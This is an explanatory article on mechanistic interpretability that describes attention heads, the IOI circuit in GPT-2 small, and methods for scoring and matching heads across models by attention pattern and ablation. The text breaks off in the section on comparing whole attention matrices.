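# Matching attention heads across language models by attention pattern and ablation

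## Attention heads, their named types, and what a match claims

An attention head is one of the small repeated parts of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computations trained networks perform, have found that some heads do recognisable jobs. In a few cases they have traced how a group of heads, called a circuit, produces one behaviour.

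A circuit describes one model, and tracing it is slow. Researchers who have traced one therefore want to check whether other models do the same thing in the same way without starting over. They usually look in the new model for heads that attend to the same places in the text, disable the best matches, and see whether the behaviour suffers. People use "match" to mean several things, and how much this test shows depends on which one they mean.

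### What an attention head does

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each token position has its own vector, the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. A layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP, a feed-forward block that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because a layer can affect later layers only through what it adds to the stream, and the stream itself does no processing.

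Heads are the only parts of the model that carry information from one position to another. Information about a name at the start of a sentence is available at the last word only if some head has moved it there. For each position, a head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and the weights sum to 1. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. The head then takes a weighted average of what it reads at those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

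In symbols, let the rows of $X$ be the residual vectors, one per position. A head $h$ computes

$$h(X) = A\,X\,W_{OV}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\,W_{QK}\,X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

where $A$ is the attention pattern, $d_h$ is the width of the head (often 64 or 128), and the softmax turns each row of scores into weights, with later positions blocked out. $W_{QK}$ is the product of two smaller matrices, one that produces a "query" at the position doing the reading and one that produces a "key" at each position on offer. The better a key fits the query, the more weight its position gets. $W_{OV}$ is also a product of two matrices: one extracts a "value" from each position and the other writes it out.

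A head's QK circuit determines which positions it attends to, and its OV circuit separately determines what it writes from those positions. Two heads in the same layer could share $W_{QK}$ exactly while one had $W_{OV}$ and the other $-W_{OV}$. Their outputs would cancel, but their attention patterns would be identical and so would not show this difference.

The attention pattern can also overstate how much information a head moves. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads often attend to a default token when nothing in the text fits, and that the value vector at that token tends to be small. A head may put most of its weight on the first token, the attention sink, and move almost no information.

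Heads can also affect heads in later layers. A later head reads a residual stream that includes the outputs of earlier heads, and these can change its queries, keys or values. Its attention pattern can therefore depend partly on those earlier heads.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit that most matching studies start from. It studies how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56.

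Wang and colleagues argue that the model solves the task roughly by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains, and that 26 of its 144 heads carry out most of this procedure. They worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. They replaced one head's output at a time with that head's output on a prompt with three unrelated names, let the change travel only along a chosen path through the model, and measured how far the logit difference fell.

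They also used ablation, which replaces a head's output with zeros, an average or the output from another prompt, and runs the rest of the model as usual. If the model gets worse at the task, its performance depended on that head, at least under the conditions of the test.

The table lists the 26 heads with the positions they connect on the example prompt. L9H6 means layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero.

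| Class | Heads | Acts at | Looks mainly at | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | "and" | first "John" | that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second "John" | first "John" | where the earlier "John" stands |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second "John" | "and" | the same, by another route |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final "to" | second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" |
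| Name-mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | L10H7, L11H10 | final "to" | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | final "to" | varies | mostly a name, once the name-movers are gone |

The chain starts at "and", the word after the first "John". The previous-token heads look back one token and store information about "John" at "and". This information becomes useful when the model reaches the second "John".

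At that position two groups of heads detect the repetition. The duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". The induction heads attend to the next token, "and", which they can find only because the previous-token heads have marked it as the word that followed a "John". Both groups write much the same information into the residual stream at the second "John", namely that the name has appeared before and where. Three of these heads, L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9, spread their attention over other tokens as well, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy".

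The rest happens at the final "to", where the model has to produce a name. The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and move the information to this position. There it enters the queries of the name-mover heads and makes them attend less to "John".

Wang and colleagues separated two signals in what the S-inhibition heads write, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts and found that a simple sum predicts the logit difference, with a mean error of 7% of the original value:

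$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}.$$

Each variable is 1 when its signal is intact and −1 when the signal is inverted, pointing at the wrong name or position. $S_{tok}$ is 0 when the name is random. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the identity signal. With both signals inverted, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model predicted "John" over "Mary" by almost as large a margin as it had predicted "Mary" over "John" before the inversion.

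That leaves the name-movers attending mostly to "Mary", the indirect object. Their attention to the indirect object averages 0.59, and they copy what they attend to. To test the copying separately from the attention, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for names through each head's OV matrix and counted how often the same name was among the top five logits. The rate was above 95% for all three name-movers and below 20% for an average head.

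The negative name-movers attend to the same positions as the name-movers but lower the logit of the name they attend to. With the sign of the OV matrix flipped, they score 98% on the copying test, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads help protect the model against confident mistakes.

Wang and colleagues found the backup name-movers by accident. When they ablated all three name-movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They classified the eight of these heads with the largest effect after the ablation as backup name-movers. This kind of self-repair generally makes ablation results harder to interpret.

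Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by setting every head outside it to its average output, and the remaining 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference. They also tested whether the circuit was complete. If it were, removing any set of heads from it should have the same effect as removing that set from the whole model. This was roughly true for sets chosen at random or class by class. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed several classes in ways they could not interpret. They also left the MLPs out of the circuit, although ablating all the MLPs after the first layer severely harms performance on the task. The circuit is therefore a good but partial description to compare other models against.

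### What people claim when they name a head

The names in the table imply claims of different strength. "Previous-token head" can mean only that the head attends one token back. "Name-mover" also implies an effect on the output, since the head must attend to a name and raise that name's logit. "S-inhibition head" describes a role in a circuit, in which the head's output reaches certain other heads and changes where they attend. Heads with this role attend from the last word to a repeated name, but that pattern alone does not show that a head affects the others in this way.

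In GPT-2 small, one of these claims can hold for a pair of heads while another fails. Name-movers and negative name-movers share an attention pattern but have opposite outputs. Four of the eight backup heads resemble name-movers in both attention pattern and output, yet they contribute little to the answer while the name-movers are working. L9H7, another backup head, attends from the final word to the second "John", as the S-inhibition heads do, so a search for that pattern could easily return it along with them.

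The confusion is worst with "induction head", because the term has two published definitions. Elhage and colleagues introduced it for a mechanism they found in two-layer toy models without MLPs. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is A, the mechanism predicts B. At each position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the current position. A head in the second layer uses this information in its keys, so its query at the current A matches positions whose *previous* token was A. It therefore attends to the earlier B, and its OV circuit copies B into the prediction. A single head cannot do this, because an earlier head has to supply the previous token's identity to the keys. Under this definition, calling a head an induction head is a claim about how it works inside, and Elhage and colleagues checked that claim in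 the weights.

In a second paper, less than three months later, the same group looked for such heads in large models with MLPs, where reading the mechanism off the weights is much harder. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, conceded that the earlier paper had been vague about the definition and replaced it with a test of behaviour. Feed the model a sequence of random tokens and then the same sequence again. An induction head is any head that does two things on this input:

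- prefix matching: it attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current token;
- copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Random tokens rule out the possibility that the head merely picks words that plausibly go together. But this definition doesn't specify the wiring, so a head that passes may use the two-head mechanism or something else. Elhage and colleagues had noted that some models match on more than one preceding token, and that a model with position codes in its residual stream has a second way of doing induction. Even the textbook example doesn't fit the two-head mechanism exactly. After finding a bug, they corrected a diagram of their toy model, and it now shows two of the induction heads also drawing on a head that covers the last several tokens.

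Some evidence suggests that the dependence on previous-token heads holds in bigger models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports ablations of the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads in three open models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Accuracy on synthetic induction prompts fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia, from 1.00% to zero in OLMo and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE. Ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce accuracy in Pythia or OLMo, but cut it to 1.30% in OLMoE. The two-head mechanism predicts that accuracy should fall when previous-token heads are ablated, but accuracy was already very low in all three models, and OLMoE lost most of its accuracy under the random ablation too.

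Passing the behavioural test is also weak evidence of what a head does on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 40-layer model that scores 0.85 on prefix matching and 0.20 on copying. When the text repeats a sentence in English, French and German, this head attends at each word to the word in the earlier versions that should come next in translation. They suspect that later layers process its output further, which would explain the weak copying. Another head, with scores of 0.94 and 0.69, picks out earlier lines that follow the same template as the current one.

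The IOI circuit offers the clearest example. L5H5 and L6H9 pass the test on repeated random tokens. Wang and colleagues found both among the five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and among the twenty that contribute most to the next token, so they are induction heads by the behavioural definition. In the IOI prompt, however, plain induction would wrongly predict "and", the word that followed "John" last time. These heads' outputs instead give the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues say that this differs from the function in the original description, and that they did not work out how the heads do it.

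### From a pattern to a role

A head in a new model that has the right attention pattern may not have the causal role that heads of that kind had in the original circuit. The previous-token head, for example, looks trivial on its own because it just attends to the previous token. Elhage and colleagues remark that anyone who did not know about the induction heads downstream would completely misunderstand what it is for. Its role depends partly on those other heads, which in a new model may be missing or may take their input from somewhere else.

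In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested whether a head's attention pattern predicts its causal role, using four tasks and three models of about a billion active parameters. For each of the twelve combinations of task and model, Xu selected heads by pattern and ablated them. No two combinations had both the same kind of head as the main cause and an effect of similar size. This is one study of three fairly small models, but it is enough to show that a head's role can't be assumed from its pattern.

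To test a head in the new model, researchers must first find it, and the head numbers from the old model don't help. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the order of the heads doesn't matter. As Li and Shen (2026) explain in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, renumbering the heads in a layer and moving their weights with them leaves the model's function unchanged. The 6 in L9H6 is therefore arbitrary and depends on how training began. If the same architecture is trained on the same data from a different random start, the counterpart of head 6 may be at any of the twelve positions in its layer, or the layer may not have one. For this reason, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares each head with every head in the same layer of the retrained model, and *Merging Text Transformer Models from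 Different Initializations* (2024) has to solve for the pairing of heads before it can combine two models.

Even layer numbers don't correspond between models of different sizes. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks heads by their attention on repeated random tokens. In Pythia-160m the top five are L4H6, L4H10, L5H0, L5H6 and L8H2. In Pythia-2.8B, from the same family of models, they are L3H11, L5H1, L5H5, L6H2 and L13H24. Pythia-160m has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it has no L13H24. Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads, and its L5H5 has the same label as the L5H5 in GPT-2 small only by coincidence.

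Comparing the weights directly does not solve this problem. Li and Shen show that multiplying a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix leaves the attention scores unchanged if the key matrix is adjusted to compensate. Rotating the whole residual stream also leaves them unchanged, provided every component that reads from it or writes to it is rotated too. Two heads that do the same thing may therefore have weights that look unrelated. Li and Shen estimate the rotation between the two models before comparing the QK and OV products, but this works only if both residual streams have the same width.

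The attention pattern avoids all of these difficulties. Renumbering and rotation do not change it, and its size depends only on the number of tokens, so a 160-million-parameter model and one twenty times larger produce tables of the same shape whenever they split the prompt into the same tokens. Recording it also takes only an ordinary run of the model. Researchers therefore start their search with the attention pattern, even though it covers only the QK half of a head.

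## Scoring every head for known attention patterns

A model with 1,024 heads produces 1,024 attention patterns for every prompt, too many to read by eye, so researchers reduce each pattern to a score. They build an input for which they know where a head of a given type should attend, run the model, and measure how much attention each head puts there.

### Repeated random tokens

The usual input is a block of $n$ random tokens followed by the same block again, with a beginning-of-sequence token, written [BOS] here, in front. If [BOS] sits at position 0, the first copy fills positions 1 to $n$ and the second fills $n+1$ to $2n$. Let $A_{i,j}$ be the weight that a head gives to position $j$ when it reads at position $i$. Three of the head types in the IOI circuit then have a target at a fixed distance:

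- a previous-token head looks from $i$ to $i-1$;
- a duplicate-token head looks from $i$ to $i-n$, the earlier copy of the same token;
- an induction head looks from $i$ to $i-n+1$, the token after that earlier copy.

In the table of weights, each rule picks out a diagonal line of cells. The score is the average along that line:

$$\text{previous} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-1}, \qquad \text{duplicate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n}, \qquad \text{induction} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}.$$

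In the sequence [BOS] x y z x y z, $n$ is 3 and the second x is at position 4. Its duplicate-token target is position 1, the first x, and its induction target is position 2, the y after the first x.

| Reading position | Previous-token target | Duplicate-token target | Induction target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (x) | 3 (z) | 1 (x) | 2 (y) |
| 5 (y) | 4 (x) | 2 (y) | 3 (z) |
| 6 (z) | 5 (y) | 3 (z) | 4 (x) |

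A head that gives its three induction targets weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has an induction score of 0.8. Real tests use longer blocks and average over many of them. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues used these three diagonal averages to label heads in the Pythia models.

The same few lines of code work on almost any model. In *Induction Mosaic*, Nanda ran repeated random tokens through about 40 open models, including some small ones he trained for interpretability work. He drew a heat map for each model, with layers across, heads down and the induction score as the colour. The maps quickly show which heads deserve a closer look, but they cover only attention, so a head with a high score has passed half of the behavioural test for induction heads.

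The offset is easy to get wrong. A page by the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, defines the score as attention from a token back to those that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats". Taken literally, this definition gives the diagonal $i-n-1$. The target for the second y in the example would then be position 1 instead of position 3, and a perfect induction head would score zero.

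Random tokens keep meaning out of the test and also make the target unambiguous. Each token normally occurs once per block, so each token in the second copy has exactly one earlier occurrence. In ordinary text, a token can have several possible targets. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "the", which can come before many different nouns in one text, so a head that matches only on "the" cannot choose among them. The paper also points to earlier work on models trained on artificial languages, in which some induction heads matched a prefix of two tokens instead of one. In a repeated random block, heads that match on one token and heads that match on several have the same targets, except possibly near the start of the second copy, where the preceding tokens have not yet repeated.

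Scoring heads on random tokens can also miss approximate matching. Olsson and colleagues proposed that many heads in large models complete a pattern when the current token only resembles an earlier one. Random tokens have few meaningful near-matches, so a head that specialises in near-matches may score low on them and still contribute a lot to the model's predictions on real text.

Another problem with repeating one block is that every target lies the same distance back. A head that always attends $n-1$ tokens back, whatever the tokens are, gets a perfect induction score in the second copy. Researchers can detect such a head by changing the block length, because its score will fall sharply.

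Wang and colleagues first found their duplicate-token and induction heads by path patching, and only then ran the model on random sequences. A search through a new model starts with the pattern score.

### Scores on task prompts

Random tokens contain no names, so they cannot show whether a head looks at the indirect object. For name-mover and S-inhibition heads, Xu measured attention on IOI prompts instead, from the last position. Let $a(\cdot)$ be a head's attention from that position, averaged over the prompts, and let John₁ and John₂ be the two mentions of the subject. The two scores are

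$$\text{name-mover} = \frac{a(\text{Mary})}{\max\big(a(\text{John}_1),\,a(\text{John}_2)\big)}, \qquad \text{S-inhibition} = \frac{\max\big(a(\text{John}_1),\,a(\text{John}_2)\big)}{\max\big(a(\text{Mary}),\,\varepsilon\big)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The 500 prompts use both name orders equally often. If Mary always came first, a head that attends to the first name would be mistaken for a name-mover. Every name is a single token for all three models, so each name's position is known from the wording.

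For S-inhibition, Xu required a ratio of at least 2 and at least 10% of the head's attention on one mention of John, then ranked the heads by that attention. The name-mover formula sets no minimum for attention. A head with 2% of its attention on Mary and 0.1% on John would score 20, about the same as the study's top candidate, Pythia 1B's L13H1, which scored 19.93. The original name-movers put an average of 59% of their attention on Mary, so it helps to check the raw attention as well as the ratio.

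Taking the top five heads in each model also hides differences in their scores. The fifth name-mover candidate scored 4.66 in Pythia 1B but 2.25 in OLMo 1B, so the OLMo candidate attends to Mary only about twice as much as to John.

The S-inhibition score can also select heads that are not S-inhibition heads. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but the formula accepts attention to either one. Wang and colleagues describe a backup name-mover that attends mostly to the first "John" and copies it, and such a head could pass as an S-inhibition head. The name-mover score cannot distinguish name-movers from negative name-movers, because that requires testing what the head writes.

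### The TransformerLens detector

TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for studying the internals of language models, includes a function that scores every head against a pattern. Its documentation, *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, lists previous-token, duplicate-token and induction as built-in patterns, and users can also supply their own. Each pattern is a table $D$ the same size as the head's attention pattern, usually with a 1 in every cell where the head should attend and a 0 elsewhere.

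The function offers two ways to compare the tables. For $T$ tokens, and with no positions excluded, they are

$$s_{\text{mul}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{i,j}D_{i,j}}{\sum_{i,j} A_{i,j}}, \qquad s_{\text{abs}} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i,j}\big|A_{i,j}-D_{i,j}\big|.$$

The default, "mul", gives the share of the head's total attention that falls on the marked cells. "Abs" subtracts the average mismatch per row from 1, so it runs from −1 to 1. If two cells in the same row are marked, "mul" gives the same result whether the head splits its attention between them 0.2 and 0.8 or 0.5 and 0.5. "Abs" can test for an exact split, such as 0.2 and 0.8. The documentation recommends "mul" for exploring and "abs" for precise tests.

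Both scores differ from the diagonal average because they include rows where the head has no target. On [BOS] x y z x y z, only three of the seven positions have an induction target, so a perfect induction head scores 3/7, or about 0.43, on "mul". The four rows without a target lower "abs" to 3/7 too. For a block of $n$ tokens repeated once, the maximum is $n/(2n+1)$, which is always just under one half. A perfect previous-token head scores 6/7 on the same seven tokens. Someone comparing the raw scores could conclude that a model's induction heads are much weaker than its previous-token heads, even when both are perfect.

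An option called exclude_bos removes attention to the first token before scoring. If a perfect induction head attends to [BOS] whenever it has no match, this option raises its score from 3/7 to 1. It can also inflate a weak head's score. At a position where a head puts 95% of its attention on [BOS] and 4% on the target, the head scores 0.8. A similar option removes each token's attention to itself.

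The source code reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) has two problems. First, if a user asks for a built-in pattern on a list of prompts, the function scores each prompt with the default settings and ignores exclude_bos, the choice of "abs" and any restriction to particular heads, without a warning. Second, with "mul", the exclusion options overwrite the stored attention patterns instead of a copy. If the user passes in saved patterns and reuses them, the attention to the first token is gone, so a later check for attention sinks will find none.

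Leaving out [BOS] creates a smaller error. The first random token then likely becomes the attention sink, and it is also the duplicate-token target of its own second copy. A head that only attends to this sink can get up to $1/n$ of a perfect duplicate-token score, which is a third for a block of three tokens and 2% for a block of fifty.

### Xu's recipe and its selectivity score

A month before the IOI comparison, Xu described the general method in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. It has an optional ranking that needs no attention pattern, a screen for known patterns, and an ablation that compares the selected heads with random heads from the same layers. This section covers the screen.

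The work is a single-author preprint from May 2026, with public code. Xu applied the recipe to models from 51 million to 7 billion parameters, but used one fixed evaluation batch for each kind of test and only partly checked how much the results depend on that batch. Xu trained the smallest model six times from different random starts, but every other model comes from a single training run.

The batch for induction has 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains filler, a random pair A B, more filler, and A again at the end. Xu measured attention from that last A to the targets of six classes: induction, previous-token, duplicate-token, first-token, self (the current position) and local (the average over positions two to five back).

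Each sequence gives one measurement per head, whereas a repeated block gives $n$. Xu tested how much the labels depend on the choice of position by relabelling the 30 top-ranked heads of a 124-million-parameter model at five positions between 50 and 255. Eleven of 14 self-attending heads kept their label at all five positions, as did seven of nine previous-token heads. Xu estimates that about 20% of labels are unreliable, mostly because of confusion between self and previous-token heads, and suggests classifying at several positions. This check does not work for the five induction heads, because their target exists only where a token repeats.

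Instead of raw attention, Xu uses selectivity, a ratio of attention at the target to a baseline. The preprint prints this formula, where $a$ is the attention to the target positions, $T$ the number of tokens and $k$ the number of target positions:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{a}{1/(T-k)} = a\,(T-k).$$

The reported results can't have come from this formula. Attention never exceeds 1, so with 256 tokens and one target the largest possible value is 255. The preprint reports 27,776 for one previous-token head and about $9.8\times10^{7}$ for another, Pythia 1B's L3H5.

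Another part of the same preprint describes the ratio as attention to the target over attention to an average *other* position. For one head in the smallest model it lists 0.228 on the target, 0.003 on an average other position, and a selectivity of 76, which is 0.228 divided by 0.003. If the other positions share whatever attention is left, then

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{a}{(1-a)/(T-k)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{\text{selectivity}}{\text{selectivity}+T-k}.$$

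This ratio has no upper limit, since the denominator goes to zero as the head puts everything on the target. With 256 tokens and one target, a selectivity of 50 means $50/(50+255)$, or about 16% of the head's attention. A selectivity of 100 means $100/(100+255)$, or about 28%. The same threshold is much stricter on a short input and much laxer on a long one:

| Selectivity | Attention to target, 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
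|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32% | 11% | 3% |
| 50 | 44% | 16% | 5% |
| 100 | 61% | 28% | 9% |

So anyone who borrows Xu's thresholds also has to borrow the sequence length, or convert them.

Even the corrected formula doesn't fit every score. Pythia 1B's L4H1 scores 1,433 for the first token, 73 for the previous token and 70 for the current token. Under that formula, the head would have to put 85%, 22% and 22% of its attention on these tokens, which adds up to 129%. On another test, with prompts of five one-token items, Xu gives L3H5 a self-attention score of 9.5, although the head puts 7% of its attention on the current token and 91% on the previous one. If the 91% counted towards the baseline, the score would be below 1. The baseline therefore seems to average only over positions that aren't targets of any class.

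This changes little for a head without a second position that gets much attention, and the 16% and 28% still hold approximately. It changes a lot for a head with an attention sink. If a head puts 80% of its attention on the first token, the baseline excludes that token and averages the small amount of attention left on the other positions, so about 3% on the induction target is enough for a selectivity of 50. Raw attention and selectivity would rank this head very differently.

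At the high end of the scale, selectivity exaggerates differences. A score of 27,776 corresponds to roughly 99% of attention on the target, and a score of $9.8\times10^{7}$ to more than 99.999%. The second score is about 3,500 times the first, but the raw attention is nearly the same, and for most purposes the two heads do the same thing.

Low-precision number formats can also make scores this large unreliable. Researchers often run models in fp16, a 16-bit format whose smallest positive value is about $6\times10^{-8}$. A selectivity of $9.8\times10^{7}$ implies an average baseline weight of about $10^{-8}$. In fp16, individual weights that small round to zero, and the ratio then depends on the few larger weights that don't, or on a constant added to avoid dividing by zero. Xu had to switch to the 32-bit format for early checkpoints of Pythia 1B because baseline attention rounded to zero.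 It is safer to compute attention in 32 bits and report the raw share next to the ratio.

### Heads that rest on the first token

Xu labels each head with the class for which its selectivity is highest, if that selectivity is at least 30. In models with about a billion active parameters, the label is usually "first-token". At the end of training, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* counts 54% of the heads in Pythia 1B as first-token heads and 78% in OLMo 1B, with OLMoE 1B-7B in between. In the 124-million-parameter model, only 20% of heads are first-token heads. Xu found none in layers 0 and 1 of any model at any checkpoint.

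The exact shares depend on the checkpoint and perhaps on details of the measurement. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), a companion study of the same three models during training, reports 80.9% for OLMo and 75.8% for OLMoE at the last checkpoints it studied. OLMo's share rose from 7.4% after 117 billion training tokens to 70.3% at the next published checkpoint, after 264 billion, while OLMoE's rose gradually throughout training.

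A head labelled "first-token" can also have other functions. In Pythia 410M, L11H14 has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, so its best class is first-token. If both scores share the same baseline, they correspond to at most about 44% of its attention on the first token and 19% on the induction target. Removing this one head halves the model's induction accuracy, but a search through the heads labelled "induction" would miss it.

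This mixture is unsurprising for an induction head. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a two-layer model whose induction heads often attend to the first token when the current token has no earlier copy. A head that attends to the first token by default and shifts only part of its attention when there is a match will score in both classes.

For this reason, Xu screens for induction without looking at the best class, and counts every head with an induction selectivity of 50 or more as a candidate. In Pythia 410M this screen found 11 heads, whereas only one of the 30 top-ranked heads had an induction label. The previous-token screen is stricter. It requires both a selectivity of at least 100 and previous-token as the best class, so it would miss a previous-token head with an even stronger sink.

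Sinks also cause the opposite error. A strong sink shrinks the baseline, so a head can get a high ratio for another position even when it pays little attention to that position. In a task that asks a model which city a person lives in, first-token was the best class for four of Xu's top five candidates in Pythia 1B and all five in OLMo 1B. Discarding such heads in advance improved the set of candidates in Pythia, but in OLMo it removed heads that the task depended on. Reporting a head's attention to the sink alongside its target score at least shows which candidates need individual tests.

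### Thresholds and null scores

Xu chose a cut-off of 50 for induction from Pythia 410M, where ablating every head above it reduced induction accuracy to zero. Xu applied the same cut-off to the three larger models and later tried other values on them. In OLMoE, cut-offs of 30 and 50 select the same four heads. Pythia 1B has three candidates at 50, six at 30 and 11 at 10, and the three strongest account for 94% of the ablation effect. In OLMo, two heads score above 100, and lowering the cut-off adds almost nothing. So 50 is a workable default, but not a natural boundary between induction heads and the rest. The cut-off for previous-token heads is higher, at 100, because their selectivities are generally much higher.

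To find out what counts as noise, Xu also computed the same ratio for randomly chosen positions with no special relation to the last token. Xu drew 500 such positions for each model and used the 99th percentile of these null scores as a threshold. In Pythia 1B, 33 of 128 heads (25.8%) have an induction selectivity above the threshold, compared with 4.7% of heads in OLMo and 27.3% in OLMoE.

Only three of those 33 heads in Pythia reach 50, so beating the null is a very weak test. It rules out chance, but because the null positions are ordinary filler, a head with a mild preference for anything near a repeated token would also pass. Xu therefore uses a selectivity of 2, which is above the null level in every model, only as a first filter. It removes 62% to 79% of heads and keeps every head that scores 10 or more.

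*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) takes the top 1% and the top 3% of heads by prefix-matching score instead of using a fixed cutoff. This needs no calibration and works for any sequence length, but it always returns some heads, even from a model that has no induction heads. It also fixes the number of heads in advance, so the top 1% of a 128-head model is always a single head.

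Tigges and colleagues used an even looser rule in their study of IOI, counting a head as an induction or duplicate-token head if its score was above average. They applied this rule only to heads that path patching had already linked to the S-inhibition heads, and then looked at the attention patterns by hand. It would be far too loose for a search through a whole model, because a researcher with less causal evidence beforehand needs a stricter cut-off. Tigges and colleagues concede that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that applying the same one to every checkpoint still allows a fair comparison.

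### Ranking heads without a pattern

All these scores need a pattern to look for. The optional first step of Xu's recipe tries to find specialised heads without one, by measuring how varied a head's output is. It runs the model on $N$ prompts, collects the head's output vector at the same position in each, and stacks them into a matrix with $N$ rows. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of this matrix measure how strongly the outputs extend along each of a set of independent directions. From these, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* computes

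$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

If the head writes in the same direction on every prompt, one $p_i$ is 1 and PR is 1. If its outputs spread evenly over ten directions, PR is 10. Xu calls this entropy-based quantity the participation ratio, but others usually call it effective rank and use "participation ratio" for $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which behaves similarly but gives different values.

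PR is near 1 for a head that always reads from the first token, because it writes nearly the same thing each time, and high for a head that finds a different word in each prompt. In the smallest model, four heads went from a PR of about 2 to about 22 as the model learned to retrieve a codeword from earlier text. Xu found these heads without giving the method the codeword's position.

A single reading can mislead, because untrained heads spread their attention over everything. Heads in layer 0 of the Pythia models start with a PR of about 60 and fall to somewhere between 2 and 30. Xu therefore adds up PR over training,

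$$I = \sum_t \max(\mathrm{PR}_t - 1,\,0)\;\Delta\log(\text{tokens}_t),$$

where $t$ runs over saved checkpoints and the last factor is the increase in the logarithm of the number of training tokens since the previous one. This favours heads that stay varied for a long time over heads whose PR merely swings widely. It needs checkpoints from throughout training, which many developers don't publish. Without them, Xu suggests using the final model on several subsets of the prompts.

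In the 124-million-parameter model, 28 of the 30 top-ranked heads fitted one of the six classes: 14 self, nine previous-token and five induction. So the ranking picks out heads with recognisable patterns, but it doesn't identify the pattern or the task. It is also worse at finding induction heads in larger models. Only three of the 11 induction candidates in Pythia 410M were in the top 30, and in the three models with about a billion active parameters, most of the top-ranked heads are general-purpose heads in layers 0 and 1.

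A researcher who already knows the pattern from another model can skip ranking the heads and score every head directly. Xu argues that ranking first reduces the risk of finding matches by chance when trying many patterns on many heads. But the induction screen checks every head regardless of rank, so ranking doesn't reduce that risk for the screen.

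## Comparing whole attention matrices between training runs

A pattern score can find only the kinds of head that someone has already described. To find counterparts without specifying a pattern first, researchers can run the same prompts through two models and compare the heads' full attention matrices cell by cell. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020), an early example, pairs each head with the most similar head elsewhere. It measures similarity using the distance between the two matrices, their correlation, or their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Cosine similarity is another common choice.

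### How the matching works

This example uses a three-token prompt, a head P from one training run, and two heads, Q and R, from a second run of the same model. Each cell below lists the attention weights in token order.

| Reading position | P (run 1) | Q (run 2) | R (run 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 |

Flattening a table means writing its rows one after another as a single list, so P becomes (1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Cells for later positions are always zero and can be left out. The cosine similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$ is

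$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}.$$

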